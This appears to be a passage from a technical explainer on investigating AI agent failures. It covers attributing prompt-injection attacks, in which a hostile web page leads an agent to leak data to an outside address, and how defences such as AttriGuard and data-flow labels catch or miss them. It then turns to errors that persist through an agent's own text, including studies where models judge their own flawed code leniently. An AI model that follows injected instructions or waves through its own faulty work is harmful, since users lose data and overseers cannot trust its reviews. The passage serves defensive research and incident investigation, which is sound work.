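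AttriGuard's replay keeps the agent's earlier actions and text unchanged, so that a different choice can't come from a random change of plan. But if the agent has already written the injected instruction into its plan, the replay keeps that instruction unchanged too, and the model would probably make the same call again. AttriGuard checks only tool calls, not the agent's text, so it would not have stopped the agent from writing the plan either. Catching this case would require starting the replay before the agent wrote the plan, which would bring back the random variation that the method tries to avoid.

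Outside text can also be a legitimate influence. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. If the agent has to look up Alice's account number, the result must influence the transfer, although the user alone chose the recipient.

Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases in which only the source of one such value changed. In all 24, moving the value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result shifted a score like CausalArmor's towards indicating an attack, with both scoring models they used. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than changing the action to one the user had not authorised, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice.

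They also tested AttriGuard on these cases. It blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But in live runs on 14 tasks, it lowered the rate of a chosen unauthorised outcome from 24% to 3% when the outside text conflicted with the user's request. AttriGuard can therefore stop attacks, but a blocked call is weak evidence that one took place.

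### Influence scores and data-flow records

A data-flow record doesn't estimate influence. It labels each piece of text with its source and passes the labels on to whatever the system produces from it. For a model call with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, a cautious rule gives the output y every label found in any input:

L(y) = L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ …

In the incident, the summary and the email call both get the labels of the user and all three suppliers' pages. Restating the instruction in new words can't remove a label, because the labels don't depend on wording. As long as the software logs every input, the labels include the true source.

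The drawback is that the list soon includes everything. An honest email to Priya would have the same labels as the leak, because the agent wrote both after reading the pages. Ahad and colleagues cite Agent-Sentry, a system based on such records. Its developers saw harmless actions whose arguments came entirely from untrusted sources.

A system can avoid some of this by limiting what the model reads before it decides. CaMeL plans its steps from the user's request without reading outside content. He et al. found that CaMeL also stopped all their standard attacks. However, its performance on ordinary tasks fell by about 20%, and it used about five times as many tokens.

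Influence scores narrow the list of possible sources and can point to a single sentence, but they can miss the source when two pages contain the same instruction or when the scorer traces the action back only as far as the model's summary. It makes sense to take the candidates from the data-flow record, use influence scores to decide which to examine first, and remove a source from the list only after a rerun without it still produces the action.

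Neither method shows whether the user authorised the action. For that, the investigator has to compare the action with what the user asked for.

### Steps for an investigation

1. Save the evidence before anyone edits the page, the summary or the agent's memory.
2. Compare the tool call with the user's messages. Choose as the target the part that the user didn't request, such as the extra address.
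3. List all the untrusted text that could have reached the call, including through summaries and memories.
4. Trace the target recursively. If the trace reaches a memory, continue in the session that created it.
5. When the trace reaches a page or document, score its sentences and look for other copies of the instruction.
6. Rerun the agent from just before it read the instruction, with and without that text, and let it write its plan and summary again. Use simulated tools so that it can't send real emails.
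7. Search later summaries and memory files for restatements, and remove them before the agent resumes work.

Suppose that in step 6 the agent adds the outside address in 17 of 20 runs with the instruction and in none of 20 without it. That is strong evidence that the instruction caused the leak. It doesn't prove that the agent would never add the address without the instruction, since zero cases in 20 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

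Besides the usual log of model calls, tool results and replaced text, the investigator should keep the following:

| Evidence to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The page, email or file as the agent received it, including hidden text | Whether the instruction was there at the time |
| The user's original messages, stored separately from any summary | Whether the user asked for the action |
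| Every version of each memory file, with the session that changed it | Which session saved the instruction or moved it to a more trusted file |
| A list of the memories that each session loaded | Whether a stored instruction could have reached the action |
| The settings and results of all reruns | How often the action occurs with and without the instruction |

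## Finding where an error began and whether the model's own text sustains it

Suppose that in the dishwasher example, the model writes "May" in its notes by mistake, then repeats the wrong month in its answer, a reminder and a renewal form. The investigator has to find the first wrong span, which is the line in the notes. The investigator also has to find out whether that line caused the later mistakes, since the model might have misread the contract again each time.

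### Locating the first wrong step

A span can be wrong because the model made a mistake there, or because it worked correctly from something that was already wrong. In an invented example, a model keeps a running total:

| Turn | Number to add | Correct total | Model's total | Is the total right? | Is the addition right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | −5 | 7 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
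| 3 | 30 | 37 | 36 | No | No |
| 4 | 8 | 45 | 44 | No | Yes |

The error began at turn 3. Turn 4 added correctly (36 + 8 = 44) but started from turn 3's wrong number. The investigator therefore has to check each step against both the earlier text it used and the right answer.

Recursive attribution shortens the search by listing the spans that the wrong output drew on. If a span contains the error but none of its sources do, the error probably began in that span. An attribution graph needs its extra source there to represent the model's own contribution. TPA is less useful for finding that point because it gives one total for all past output.

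Some errors never appear as a false statement in the model's text. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives examples such as a missing filter, a wrong ID and a biased search. Later steps reuse the result as if it were correct, so the final output can be consistent with everything before it and still be wrong. Agents also tend to patch a problem where it shows up without rechecking their earlier assumptions.

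Asking a model to find the mistake is unreliable. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) treats locating the wrong step as an unsolved problem, and cites earlier work in which models could repair an error once told where it was but could not find it themselves.

### Why later errors don't show that the first one caused them

Hard tasks can produce both early and late errors, so the two can be correlated even when the early errors don't cause the late ones. In an invented example, half the tasks are easy, with a 5% chance of a mistake at each of two steps, and half are hard, with a 50% chance at each. A mistake at the first step has no effect on the second. Across all tasks, the second step still goes wrong 46% of the time after a first-step mistake and 21% of the time otherwise. A reader of these transcripts would wrongly conclude that the first mistake made the second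 more likely.

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured both how failed actions in an agent's history correlate with task completion and how they affect it. They used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks through text commands. Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of its tasks when its history contained no failed actions, but only 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages filled at least 40% of the history.

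They then paused unfinished runs and continued copies of each from the same state, with the same number of actions left. In some copies they first inserted one to three failed actions that changed nothing in the household, and in others they inserted the same amount of neutral text. Three failed actions lowered the success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, but neutral text of that length lowered it by almost 6. Across all settings, failed actions lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did.

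That is far less than the 33-point gap in the unedited runs. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a history that is 40% errors probably contains more than three failures. Still, most of the gap could easily come from task difficulty.

### Self-conditioning

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) set the error rate in the model's history. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so failures must come from carrying out the steps.

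All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this first test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate could explain that. If a model gets each turn right with probability p, it gets through t turns without a mistake with probability

pᵗ

and p = 0.955 is low enough to bring this down to one half at t = 15. But the accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so inherited errors can't explain the fall.

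To separate the effect of length from the effect of past mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was below its starting level, which is the effect of length. Accuracy dropped further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

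Larger models had less trouble with long histories but were no less prone to self-conditioning. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added errors to it. This may be because models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, and larger models do this better.

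Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps did not eliminate the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the pattern. Another possibility is that these models no longer had the reasoning from earlier turns in their context and so worked out each turn afresh. If that is the main reason, recent Claude and GPT models may be less protected, because they keep earlier reasoning by default.

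The artificial histories were prefilled rather than written by the model. This probably matters little here, since a one-number reply has almost no style for a model to recognise. It is harder to determine how common self-conditioning is in agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, but one can't tell from a finished transcript whether self-conditioning or the difficulty of the task caused a failure.

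### A wrong value that persists

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored three parts of a 400-step task separately. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, received one record at a time. It replied with a count of the records so far, the record's code and the sum of two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of the code and sum. The model's replies, including any mistakes, stayed in the context.

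After step 200, the chance of a first mistake in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% to 1.1% per step. The rate for codes and sums stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% throughout, and the count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. A single score for the whole task would not have shown this difference.

Even duplicate recognition got worse only in some cases. When a code had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. The extra mistakes came partly from repeats 150 or more steps apart, most of which can only occur late in a run. The rest were new codes that the model reported as duplicates, and these false reports rose from 1 to 39. The increase also appeared when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, so self-conditioning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. That check rests on just five late errors on each of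 two machines.

Serval also edited one of the model's replies, at around step 100, to make its count 10 too high. Sixteen to 20 steps later, the count was still 10 too high in all 20 runs. The model had added one to the previous count each time, so every one of those later replies would be correct by the scoring rule in the running-total experiment.

An investigator should therefore distinguish persistence from self-conditioning. If the wrong date, May, was copied from the notes into every later document, correcting it everywhere should end the problem. But if a history full of mistakes has made new, unrelated mistakes more likely, correcting one date will do little to prevent them.

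### Errors carried through a conversation

Researchers noticed a similar pattern within single answers before agents were common. According to *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), a 2023 paper by Muru Zhang and colleagues on "snowballing" hallucinations found that once a model has made something up, the text that follows often agrees with it.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took 350 real multi-turn conversations between people and chatbots and had four models, three open-weight ones and GPT-5.2, answer the user's later messages with different amounts of history. GPT-5 then compared each answer with the same model's answer given the full history. Its judgments of quality matched a human's in 74 of 80 cases.

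| History the model received | Models with quality comparable to full history |
|---|---|
| All user turns, and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 of 4 |
| All user turns, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing except the current message | 0 of 4 |

The one-sentence summaries often did better than the full replies. Models tended to repeat what they had already generated when the full replies were in the context. So little history was enough partly because 36.4% of the user's messages were self-contained.

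Earlier replies could also cause errors. In one conversation, a user asked for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model carried over a distance setting from its UMAP code, which introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when the earlier reply was left out of the context. Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. A judge model found it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, most often where the model kept to an earlier approach after the user had asked for something else.

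To check that length was not the cause, the researchers took the 96 replies in the three most common categories, replaced all earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no pollution in any of the new answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can't carry over a UMAP setting from a history that contains no UMAP code. Comparing overall quality with and without the filler would better test the effect of length.

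In the main test, the earlier replies came from the original chatbots, so they were again prefills. In another version, the researchers put each model's own replies back into the context, and leaving those replies out often gave results comparable to keeping them.

A model still sometimes needs the text it wrote earlier. One user asked for references and then wrote "The second one is not working", which makes no sense without the list. Comments on a draft or a bug in code the model wrote also depend on the earlier text. In Serval's task, the count in the model's last reply was the easiest way to know the next count.

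### Errors in the model's own turn

If a model reads the same false statement in its own turn and in the user's, it may correct one and not the other. Tsui tested this with 14 open-weight models that had no training in reasoning. He placed an identical error either in the model's unfinished reply or in the user's message, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is

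1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

and it averaged 64.5%. A model that corrected the error in the user's turn clearly had the knowledge to do so.

The effect was much smaller for mistakes that the models had made themselves. When Tsui moved these mistakes to the user's turn, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model often makes a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to avoid it, and moving the mistake doesn't supply that knowledge. The design also changes both where the mistake appears and whether the model is continuing a reply or starting a new one.

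Chen and colleagues left the wrong claim in the model's reasoning and added a second copy as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the agent's memory. They also asked the model to check its work. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these copies made the model significantly more likely to say explicitly that the claim was wrong, by 23 to 93 percentage points. A second copy inside the reasoning barely increased this likelihood in the one setting where they tried it. Final answers did not improve significantly, since models often reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. How often a model flags an error is therefore a poor measure of how much damage the error does.

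Khullar and colleagues separately varied the turn in which the work appeared and its true author. They call the resulting leniency self-attribution bias. It is unrelated to Nguyen's self-attribution fallacy, which is a mistake made by the person reading a trace. The bias was strongest when the model rated something it had actually generated, and much weaker or absent for another model's work in the same position, at least in the coding tests. In simulated computer use, models were sometimes too lenient with prewritten actions as well.

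The bias mostly affected ratings of bad work. When models rated their own code in a fresh conversation, they rated the correct patch above the incorrect one in about 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when they rated the code in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when they rated it in the same turn. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code with a planted security flaw.

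If a model is lenient toward its own errors partly because it wrote the text, experiments that insert errors by hand will understate that leniency.

### A two-by-two test

Comparing an error in two different turns is not enough to show that the label matters, because moving correct text could also change the model's accuracy. The investigator needs four conditions. In this invented example, the text is a completed note, either correct or with one error, and the model then answers a question that depends on it:

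| Where the note appears | Accuracy without the error | Accuracy with the error | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's turn | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| User's turn | 88% | 75% | 13 points |

The error costs 13 points even when it appears to come from the user. The other 17 points of the 30 depend on the label:

(90 − 60) − (88 − 75) = 17

Tsui's formula uses only the two accuracies with the error, and gives 1 − 60/75 = 20%. It would give the same 20% if the model's accuracy in its own turn were only 62% without the error. The error would then lower accuracy there by just 2 points, and the low accuracy would come from something else about the position.

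Measuring a difference between differences takes many runs. With 100 independent runs in each condition, the 95% interval around an estimate of 17 points is about 2 to 32. With 400, it is 9 to 25. Using the same questions in all four conditions usually narrows the interval.

The label "user" can itself affect the result, because a model may defer to a user or treat a statement as a request. Repeating the test with the note in a tool result would show whether the 17 points are specific to the user's turn. To also test whether it matters who actually wrote the note, the investigator can run the whole test twice, once with notes the model wrote and once with notes from another model.

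### The procedure

1. Locate the error. Trace the wrong output back through the model's own text, and find the earliest span that is wrong although its sources are right. If the origin seems to be an omission, compare that step with the instructions it was supposed to follow.
2. Correct it. Replace the wrong content with the right content in the same format and at about the same length. Remove everything the model wrote afterwards, because later text may contain copies.
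3. Rerun from that point, many times with the error and many times with the correction. The difference is the error's total influence on what follows. If the model makes the same mistake again after the correction, it has another cause, such as an ambiguous document.
4. Relabel. Put the correct and incorrect versions in another turn and rerun, as in the two-by-two test.

Another useful test is to correct only the original span and leave the later text unchanged. If the final answer is still wrong in that version but correct in step 3, the later copies of the error are sustaining it.

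For an agent, every rerun has to start from the same files, database and remaining budget. Otherwise, the error's effects on the outside world will get mixed up with the effects of the model reading about it.

### Which remedies work

Reasoning before each answer is the best-supported remedy for self-conditioning, but in Khullar and colleagues' tests, giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason had no consistent effect on its leniency toward its own work. Reviewing the work in a fresh conversation is simple and worked better.

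Telling models to double-check their work has had mixed results. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total at every turn. Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking. In models without reasoning training, adding "Wait" after an inserted error reduced Tsui's blind spot by 89%. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of errors and corrections reduced it by 76%.

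Shortening the history removes errors, but also any useful context in the same turns. In the running-total task, keeping just the most recent turns improved accuracy because each turn needs only the last total. Few real tasks need so little context. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when to leave out earlier replies. It kept over 99% of the full history's performance but still used 87% of the tokens.

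Repeatedly stating the correct value can work. Serval put irrelevant text before every message, which made the count go wrong in 15 of 20 runs. When it also stated the correct count just before each message, the count never went wrong. Neutral text of the same length didn't help. A single reminder after the first mistake was unreliable. Of 15 runs, 4 stayed correct to the end, 4 recovered and later relapsed, 5 never recovered, 1 recovered only briefly, and 1 ended too soon to tell. The reminders came from the experimenter, who knew the right count. A real system would need its own reliable record.

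In ALFWorld, removing two failed actions from the history raised the success rate by 14 to 20 points, though part of that gain came from the shorter context. A more important limitation is that failed actions in ALFWorld often leave the household unchanged, whereas if an agent has saved a wrong value to a database, editing the transcript does not correct it.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested that situation. They used 319 saved states in which an agent had entered a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, and the researchers measured how many of the next few entries ended up correct:

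| Change to the history | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Neutral note added | 51% |
| Note stating the mistake and the correct value | 66% |
| Original action rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The last two histories contain the same correct value, but the rewritten one doesn't show that the grid is still wrong. Rewriting the history also lowered accuracy on other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues can't fully explain why. In a follow-up, a note that identified the mistake without giving the correct value had no clear effect, while the correct value alone produced most of the benefit.

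A second experiment varied whether a database change had really happened. When the change had not happened, a message reporting success lowered the task completion rate to 28%, from 45% with a message reporting failure. When the change had happened, the success message raised the rate from 38% to 49%. When the original step had added a database row but the message reported failure, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in about half of its runs.

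In the dishwasher example, the safest repair is to correct the renewal form itself and then add a note with the right date. If the form has already gone out with the wrong date, the note should say so.
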